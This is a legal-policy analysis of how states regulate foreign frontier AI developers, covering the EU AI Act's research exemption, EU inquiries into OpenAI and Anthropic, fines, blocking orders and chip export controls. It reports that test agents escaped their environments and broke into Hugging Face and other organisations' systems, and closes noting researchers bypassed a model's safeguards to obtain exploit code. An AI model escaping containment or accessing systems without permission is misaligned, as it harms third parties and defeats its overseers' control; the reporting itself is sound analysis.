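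The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, a provider has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act is least clear about internal deployment. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital helps a court interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, so this sentence has less legal force than its wording suggests.

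Under the recital, an unreleased model also counts as on the market if a company builds it into a product and sells the product in the Union. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this rule "rather hidden" and criticizes the Commission's guidelines for quoting it without explaining its limits. One hard case is a company that keeps its strongest model private, uses it to train a smaller one and sells only the smaller one. Because the private model is in no product, the company could argue that it has no obligations for that model.

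### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer can argue that its unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(6) separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, but this is of little help to a company that plans to sell its models.

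Such an exemption makes sense because researchers try many things that never become products, and requiring a compliance file for each experiment would mostly burden universities and small firms. The legislators also had ordinary software in mind, which can do little harm to the public while it stays in the laboratory.

Even under the exemption, companies must obey other EU law, including data protection law, while they experiment. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company that deliberately runs an agent on live websites to see how it performs may well be conducting such a trial, but an agent that reaches them by accident probably isn't taking part in one, because nobody planned to test it there.

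It is harder to say when internal deployment stops being research. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write the company's payroll software is not studying the model, but one who uses it to design the next model can call this research, and much of the work at an AI company is of that kind. Recital 97 helps somewhat by describing the excluded models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. On that wording, a model that does routine work for the company loses the exemption, even if researchers also use it. But the articles omit this narrower wording, and drafters in other jurisdictions should put it in the main text.

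### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic first tested the exemption within weeks of the Commission gaining power to enforce these rules. In the summer of 2026, agents that the two companies were testing left their test environments. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. As Tech Policy Press points out, the duties for providers had applied since the previous year, but the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from 2 August, days after the news broke.

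Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. She said the first had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. Virkkunen discussed the requests again in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

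*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nemko Digital notes that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to answer a formal charge under the Act.

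The case against the Commission is that the incidents happened during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market, and the Act exempts testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites the Euronews article, in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He also thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act supports him here, because it defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to break into Hugging Face.

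An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during the testing phase, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, presumably to strengthen the link to the EU market.

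This argument relies on the effects doctrine without naming it, and the AI Act gives it little support. Unlike the competition rules in the *Intel* case, the Act defines its own territorial scope, which for models depends on whether they are placed on the Union market. Harm in the Union may be a good reason to pass a law covering escaped models, but it doesn't show that the Act already covers them.

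The other answer relies on OpenAI and Anthropic already selling models in the Union, which makes them providers with duties of their own. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from development, and Bloomberg's sources said that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes loss of control and cyber offence, and the incidents arguably involved both. The two companies also signed the code of practice, which commits them to a framework that takes account of models still in development. On this argument, the Commission would be checking whether a company on its market had a sound process for foreseeing what could go wrong in a test, rather than regulating the test itself.

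Article 55 attaches its duties to individual models with systemic risk, and the code can't extend the Act. The company's duties therefore depend largely on which models the agents were running on. If the company built the model by further training one that it already sold in Europe, the two count as the same model under the guidelines, and the exemption for work before release would no longer apply. If the model came from a new pre-training run and was still unreleased, the company has a strong claim to the exemption. The Commission could reply that a later release opens the model's whole development to review, since its lifecycle begins with pre-training. But then the company's liability for an accident would depend on whether it later sold the model in Europe, so a serious accident would give it a reason not to sell the model there.

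OpenAI could also object to a fine because its incident came before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose one began. The Commission might answer that the duties were already in force, and that a poor risk process continuing into August was still a breach then.

The Act's wording seems to favor the companies on the break-ins themselves, at least for unreleased models. The Commission has the better argument about how the companies manage risk for models they already sell, and it would do well to build its case there. Even if it wins, it will have addressed the break-ins only indirectly, though most people would expect a frontier AI law to cover them directly.

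A legislature that is starting afresh can avoid the problem by writing a research exemption that ends at a stated point, for example: "The exemption does not apply once a model has gained access, without permission, to a computer outside the developer's control." It can then require any developer with customers in the country to contain every frontier model it tests, released or not, and to report escapes and near misses. A regulator that learns of escapes mainly from company blogs and newspapers probably lacks a reporting duty that applies early enough. In Europe, the AI Office began with what the companies chose to disclose, and the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

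### What copyright law shows about the place of training

Copyright rules already reach some training done abroad, depending on what triggers the rule. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the trigger is placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Every provider that does so must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining. According to recital 106, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the Union by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

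British copyright law covers copying only if it takes place in the United Kingdom. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty Images alleged that Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the model. But Getty had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped this part of its claim during the trial in June 2025. Stability's British nationality made no difference, because the law depends on where the copying takes place.

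Getty then tried to reach the training through the finished model, arguing that the model was an "infringing copy". British law forbids importing or distributing such a copy made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the High Court held that something intangible, such as a file, can be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited finding that some generated images had infringed its trade marks by reproducing its watermarks.

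In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A ruling for Getty would let British rights holders challenge a foreign-trained model when it enters the country. Under the High Court's reading, they have no copyright claim over the training unless they can show that some of the copying took place in Britain.

The EU's duty also has a weakness, because it requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A provider may argue that this law does not govern copying in Texas, so the policy need not cover it. The recital suggests that the policy should cover such copying, but the article does not mention where training takes place. A safety law can avoid this dispute by listing the required tests and records in its own text, so that its duties do not depend on whether another domestic law applied at the training site.

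## Making a foreign company answer: representatives, information, fines and blocking

A law can list the tests and records a foreign developer must provide, but someone still has to hand them over. Regulators usually start by requiring the company to have a representative with an address inside the territory. As a last resort, they order other companies to stop carrying the service. Between these steps come demands for information and fines, most of which a company with no office, money or customers in the country can refuse with little consequence, as several have.

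### A representative inside the territory

An authorised representative is a person or firm in the regulating state that a foreign developer appoints to deal with the authorities there. Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint one in writing before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to GDPRLocal's *Article 54*, the duty applies from 2 August 2025, and free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a frontier model with systemic risk therefore still needs a representative.

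According to Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documents for ten years, and answers the authorities' requests. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why. Such a resignation would be valuable because few other outsiders will have seen the company's files.

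William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* overstates the effect of the duty to appoint a representative when it says the duty ensures that someone within the EU's jurisdiction is always accountable for compliance. The representative need not own anything that the provider values, and the Act's fining power for general-purpose models applies only to providers. Article 99(4)(b), which Friedl cites for his view that representatives risk fines too, concerns the representatives of companies that sell high-risk systems. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), an English court similarly held that a claimant could not sue a data-protection representative for the foreign company's breach.

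A representative gives officials someone to contact, but no assets to seize if the developer ignores them. A legislature that wants stronger enforcement could make the representative jointly liable, though few firms would then take the job. It could instead require the developer to deposit a bond that the state can draw on. Neither measure matters much for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have offices in Dublin. The duty to appoint a representative is most useful for developers with European customers and no European staff.

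South Korea's AI Basic Act requires only large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. The requirement applies to a company that meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. If the representative breaks the Act, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

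| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint a representative | Non-EU providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | Foreign AI businesses above any of the three thresholds |
| Main tasks | Check and keep documents, answer requests, cooperate with the AI Office | Submit the results of safety measures, ask the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact" |
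| Highest fine for not appointing one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| When fines can begin | 2 August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year from January 2026 |

The Korean fine is too small to matter to any company that meets the Korean thresholds. Developers that want good relations with the ministry will comply with the duty, but others have almost no reason to. The thresholds are based on revenue and the number of people using a service, so they could miss a smaller developer whose model Korean firms download and run themselves.

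### Requests for information and access to the model

Once officials have an address for a company, they can send it questions. The AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and request measures such as a fix or a withdrawal (Article 93). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54* lists these powers. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and has used Article 91 on OpenAI and Anthropic.

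A request for information can work even if the company has nothing inside the territory, as long as it has a reason to reply. Under the EU's rules, failing to answer or giving a misleading answer is itself an offence. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is unsafe before it punishes a company for not answering. That would be hard to prove without the company's documents.

The British regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. In 2025 it asked 4chan, an American message board with no presence in Britain, for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk from illegal content. Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that 4chan sent neither. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October and added daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000.

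The question about revenue mattered because the largest fine Ofcom can impose depends on a company's worldwide revenue. If a company hides its revenue, Ofcom cannot calculate that maximum. The British and EU laws both address this problem with a fixed alternative, £18 million and €15 million respectively, which officials can apply without seeing the company's accounts.

Meta, TikTok and X went to the High Court in London to challenge information notices that Ofcom sent them in February 2026. Ofcom wanted detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. All three companies lost on 30 October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports. They have large businesses in Britain, so they needed a British court to excuse them from answering, whereas 4chan could ignore Ofcom's letter without going to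 court.

Written answers are limited as evidence because the company chooses what goes into them. Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. AI is easier to inspect from abroad than most industries because an evaluator in Brussels can test a model in Texas over the internet, whereas inspecting a chemical plant there would require travel and American consent.

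The company still has to provide the access. If it refuses, evaluators could buy an ordinary subscription, but they would only see the model with its safeguards in place and could not examine an unreleased model. If the model's weights are open, the regulator can download them and run its own tests without the company's cooperation. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives the Commission no power to enter a developer's premises, even in Europe. If a developer won't cooperate, the next step is a fine.

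### How large an EU fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million cap applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 5% for a company with a turnover of €300 million and half for a start-up with €30 million.

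The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The fine must be proportionate and take account of commitments under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

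The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting amounts, but the sentence that grants the Commission its power covers only fines. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could charge a company for each further day of refusal, as Ofcom did with 4chan. Other legislatures should grant that power expressly, because a single fine gives a company no reason to comply after it has paid.

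### Collecting the money

*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains how Ofcom collects a fine. If the company has assets in Britain, Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt and sends bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom often needs help from foreign police forces and private specialists to find people and property it can pursue. Some services have made this harder by incorporating in places where the company register reveals little.

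By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the fined providers were small and overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often, and they are more likely to have British assets against which unpaid fines could be enforced.

A state can sometimes reach the money that local customers owe a foreign developer, as well as any local office. Courts in many countries can order someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. If the developer has a large contract with a local bank, the state may be able to collect the fine from the bank's next payment. This works much less well with thousands of small subscriptions, and it doesn't work at all if the developer gives its model away.

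A fine can take years to collect even when the state can reach the company's money. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has levied about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is a smaller share than Ofcom has collected. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before it falls due, and companies use the time to fight it. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland can make them pay if they lose.

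### Clearview AI, which ignored most of its fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces and security agencies. It is a useful precedent for frontier AI because it built its product entirely abroad, from data about people who had never dealt with the company.

Between 2022 and 2024, four EU authorities fined Clearview AI for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million. IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20m euro fine on Clearview AI* describes the Greek fine as that authority's largest to date. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to stop. The Netherlands then fined the company €30.5 million (Fortune, 2024), which brought the total to about €96 million.

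Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom working with Italy's IrpiMedia, found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing toward its fines. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* adds that the company did not contest most of the decisions and appealed only in Britain.

| Who imposed the fines | Amount | Paid | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
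| Four EU authorities, on Clearview | About €96 million | Nothing by April 2025 | The company has no presence in the EU |
| Ofcom, on 11 online services | Over £7 million | £135,000 by October 2026 | Most of the services are overseas |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, on all companies | About €4.5 billion | Barely €20 million by September 2026 | A court must confirm each fine, and companies fight them |

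In October 2025 the privacy group noyb then filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its executives, who could face jail, as Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports. Such a threat can work even if the company has no assets in Europe. Its force depends on whether the executives ever want to travel there, so it probably matters more to people who run a global business than to those who run a domestic one. It also increases the risk of conflict with the home state, which makes it better suited to deliberate defiance than to a failure to file a form.

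In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). It held that automatically collecting and sorting people's data can amount to monitoring their behaviour, even if no human is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.

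This second point matters for AI developers because they often supply the model while a customer commits the harmful act. It suggests that a statute with wording as broad as "related to" can cover the supplier, but a court might not read a narrower AI law the same way.

The ruling is not final, because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main issues, including whether Clearview itself monitors people and whether working for foreign governments takes it outside British law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator in the case, says the appeal must fail if Clearview does monitor people.

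Clearview also argues that the deletion order could end its business (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). An order to change the product may therefore worry a company more than a fine it can leave unpaid. But the parties have spent more than four years disputing the regulator's jurisdiction, and the case must still return to the lower tribunal, which will decide whether Clearview broke the law. A drafter can avoid some of this delay by stating in the statute that it applies to foreign suppliers regardless of their customers' nationality or function.

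### 4chan, which went to court at home

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025 to stop it from applying the Online Safety Act to them. The case was still pending when Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000 in March 2026. Of that, £450,000 was for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reports that Ofcom threatened another £500 a day over the age checks, but only until 1 June, which would add around £30,000 to what 4chan owes.

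Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign government, was immune because regulating websites is not a commercial activity. He said the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He left open whether the fines violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and whether Ofcom could collect them in America.

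Ofcom won the dismissal but collected no money from it. In October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts stand in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it can't recover what it is owed. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats this as a surrender, but Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and Dawes's remark was more conditional than his title suggests. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

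Byrne also gives the best reason not to generalise from his client. By his count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms, and only four refused, all his clients. He has no motive to exaggerate Ofcom's success. But some of the other platforms may have ignored the orders rather than complied, since nine of the eleven providers that Ofcom had fined by October had not paid.

Payment is also a poor measure of whether a fine has changed a company's behaviour. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the non-paying sites had blocked British users, while three were running as before. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced that a pornography provider had introduced age checks as it received fines of £730,000. A regulator that wants children kept off a site may be content with either a block or an age check. A block would do less for an AI regulator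 worried about cyberattacks, because these can come from users anywhere.

A frontier developer is more like Meta than 4chan if it sells to banks, bids for government contracts and has staff in London or Dublin. The 4chan and Clearview cases are a better guide to a small laboratory that publishes its model weights, or to a company whose government encourages it not to comply.

### Why foreign courts won't collect

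If a foreign company doesn't pay a fine, courts in its home state will generally refuse to enforce it. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and English courts follow much the same rule. Courts also apply the rule to taxes.

A state's power to enforce its rules normally stops at its border. If an American court seized a company's bank account to pay a fine from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, it would be enforcing British law on American soil. States sometimes agree to this by treaty, but judges are reluctant to do it on their own authority. Judges also don't want to decide which foreign governments' policies deserve their help, as they would have to if they collected a British online safety fine but refused to collect a Russian one.

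The usual legal routes for foreign judgments do not cover fines. Most American states have adopted a model statute for recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which both Britain and the EU apply, covers only civil and commercial matters, and the United States has not ratified it.

American courts can also refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the US Constitution. Contreras cited a 1995 case in which a court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. He also noted that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments even where no constitutional problem arises. An AI law that only required tests for biological weapons, and did not regulate speech, would avoid the constitutional objection, but American courts could still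 refuse to enforce its fines because they are penalties.

A compensation award is more likely to be enforced abroad than a fine. If a court orders a developer to pay a hospital for damage its model caused, the judgment is a private debt, and a foreign court may recognise it if satisfied that the original court had jurisdiction over the developer. A legislature that expects to deal with companies without local assets should therefore give victims a right to sue, alongside the regulator's power to fine. It should also keep compensation separate from punishment, because a foreign court may treat a punitive award as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

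### Stopping the service

If a company won't pay fines or comply, the state can try to keep its product out of the country. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it if it doesn't. This is of little use against a provider that already ignores fines. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't empower the Commission to order internet providers or cloud companies to cut off a model. National authorities can act against products built on the model, but only one product at a time.

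British law goes further and lets Ofcom ask a court for "business disruption measures" under the Online Safety Act. These orders can require payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers and app stores to cut off access to it. They work without the foreign company's cooperation, as long as local firms obey the court. If no local firm serves the company, the court can only order internet providers to block it, and users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

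Griffiths describes several flaws in Ofcom's power to seek an order, which a drafter should avoid repeating. Ofcom must show a continuing breach, so a site that blocks British users on the day of the hearing is safe from an order and can unblock them later. Ofcom cannot seek an order merely because a company has not paid its fine. An interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one, and the law is unclear on whether an order can extend to copies of a site at new addresses. Ofcom has asked for changes on all these points.

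Italy's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows what blocking an AI company can achieve and where its limits are. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

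That stopped most new downloads of the app, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Microsoft and Amazon began to offer R1 on their cloud services in the week of the Italian order. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could also run a copy at home, and DeepSeek had released smaller versions that fit on a laptop. This hardly mattered to the Garante, because a copy that runs in Milan sends no personal data to China. But a regulator worried about what the model can do would still have to deal with those copies.

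DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators more than others. In South Korea, it appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and the app returned in April after changes. In Italy, the competition authority opened its own case in June 2025 over poor warnings that the chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek, which had earlier denied operating in Italy, offered commitments to improve the warnings, and the authority accepted them and closed the case around the turn of the year. It probably helped that the competition authority wanted a better warning, which was easy to provide, while the Garante had challenged how the service handled data.

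Blocking works poorly against downloadable weights because people can use the model without the service that officials block. Once thousands of people have copied the file, there is no single address to block. People who run their own copies don't connect to the developer, so internet providers have no traffic to stop. Users can also alter the model and republish it under another name. A recall would not work either, because the developer cannot delete copies from other people's machines.

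The largest models are easier to control than this suggests, because they need several expensive chips to run. Most businesses will rent those chips from a cloud company, and the big cloud companies have local offices, data centres and customers. By ordering these companies to stop hosting a named model, a regulator would remove it from most ordinary commercial use, although a determined criminal could still rent computers abroad. The statute needs to give the regulator this power expressly and extend it to altered copies of the model.

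Blocking also hurts the people it is meant to protect. If hospitals and software firms depend on a model, shutting it off could cause more immediate harm than the breach that led to the order, and the developer knows this. Regulators can make the threat more believable by starting with smaller steps, such as a ban on new customers or on government purchases.

### Signs that a power exists only on paper

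Before a law passes, a drafter can work out, for each power, what an official would do if the company refused to comply. For a fine, the drafter should be able to identify a bank account, a building or a customer who owes the company money. For a block, the drafter should be able to identify the local firms that would receive the order. If the official could only write to the company again, the power depends entirely on the company's goodwill.

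Once the law is in force, an unpaid fine is only weak evidence that a company is beyond the regulator's reach, as the Irish figures show. The evidence is stronger when the company neither pays nor appeals. Google hires lawyers to fight an Irish fine because it expects to have to pay if it loses. Clearview left most of its European fines unchallenged, presumably because it saw no need to spend money on lawyers. Regulators could publish, for each fine, whether the company has paid, appealed or done nothing.

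A representative can also exist in name only. One firm may lend its address to hundreds of foreign companies without ever seeing their files. The AI Office could easily check for this by asking a few representatives for a model's technical documentation at short notice. A representative that has done its job can send it within days, without having to ask the company what the documents are.

Officials may also avoid finding out whether their powers work. A regulator that fines only small, obscure services learns little about whether it could make a large developer comply, and one that never asks for access to a model won't learn whether the company would refuse. It is better to test each power early, on a minor breach by a large developer, than to use it for the first time after a serious accident.

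## Using export controls on chips and models

Fines and blocking orders do little to a developer that has no money or customers in the regulating state. Export controls can still affect such a company if it needs to buy something whose supply the state controls, such as advanced chips. The state can require a licence for the chips and attach conditions to the licence, without having authority over the developer's home market or sending inspectors abroad.

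The first American rule on advanced AI chips for China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two named AI models, and in October China proposed controls of its own.

### How American licensing follows a chip abroad

Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the country. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so many never pass through the United States. The American government controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule requires an American licence for an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule applies only to items going to destinations or users it names.

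Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips from a factory in Taiwan. Engineers designed the chips with American software, and the factory makes them with American machines, so they are direct products of American technology. They are also powerful enough to be on the American control list. Because the buyer has its headquarters in China, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The seller needs this licence even though the chips travel only from Taiwan to Malaysia, and even if none of the companies in the sale is American.

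BIS can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. The conditions can limit who uses the chips, set security standards for the data centre or require the operator to report where the chips are. If the operator later wants to sell the chips to another restricted buyer, it needs permission again. The conditions therefore apply even though American officials have no right to enter the data centre.

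The Taiwanese factory's operator complies because it will need spare parts, software updates and new machines from American suppliers, and BIS can cut these off. The data centre's operator complies because it wants to buy the next generation of chips. This makes a licence easier to enforce than a fine, since the government only has to block future supplies.

The rule's basis in international law is weaker. None of the usual grounds for jurisdiction clearly covers a sale from a Taiwanese company to a Malaysian one, unless technology can have a nationality. European governments rejected that idea in 1982, when Washington tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The United States could invoke the protective principle for chips with military uses, but it would be harder to invoke for chips that run consumer products such as shopping assistants.

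Other states can write a similar rule if they control something that is hard to replace. China did so in October 2025 with rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The rules covered goods made abroad with certain amounts of Chinese rare earths or with Chinese production technology. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls them China's first practical use of its power to control such goods, and Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) finds their terms similar to the American ones. China suspended the rules the following month under a trade truce with the United States.

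### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States still requires licences to export advanced chips to China, but its attempt to extend licensing to most of the world failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, covered the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. It restricted chip exports even to NATO allies such as Portugal (Nayyar, 2026, *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*). Data centre operators that wanted more chips could apply for a status that required them to meet American security standards. The rule was probably the most ambitious plan so far for governing foreign AI through chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

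It is hard to tell from the regulations what Chinese companies may actually buy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Nayyar reports that since May 2025 BIS has declined to enforce some licensing requirements for sales to Chinese companies, and that its May 2026 guidance didn't make clear which ones it would enforce. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures reported by S&P Global (2026). BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

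The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese companies are finding workarounds and narrowing the gap. The effect of the controls is difficult to separate from the effects of money, talent and data.

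Smuggling is one way around export controls on chips. The *Congressional Letter on Nvidia AI Chips* from Rep. Amo's office cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide mostly because outsiders can see little of the trade. The letter also cites a network, broken up by the Justice Department, that prosecutors say exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Officials can look for signs of smuggling in trade figures. If a small country imports far more AI chips than its data centres have the electricity to run, many of them are probably going somewhere else.

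A Chinese developer can also get around the controls legally by renting chips in another company's data centre abroad and using them over the internet. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that companies still rely on those opinions. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that its supporters doubt BIS has that power now.

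A developer with too few chips can also use distillation to learn from a rival's model. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its model Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges from about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) also cites a report that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. Chip controls don't prevent distillation or sales like these, so a government that wants to stop them has to control access to the models.

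### The order that shut off Anthropic's newest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

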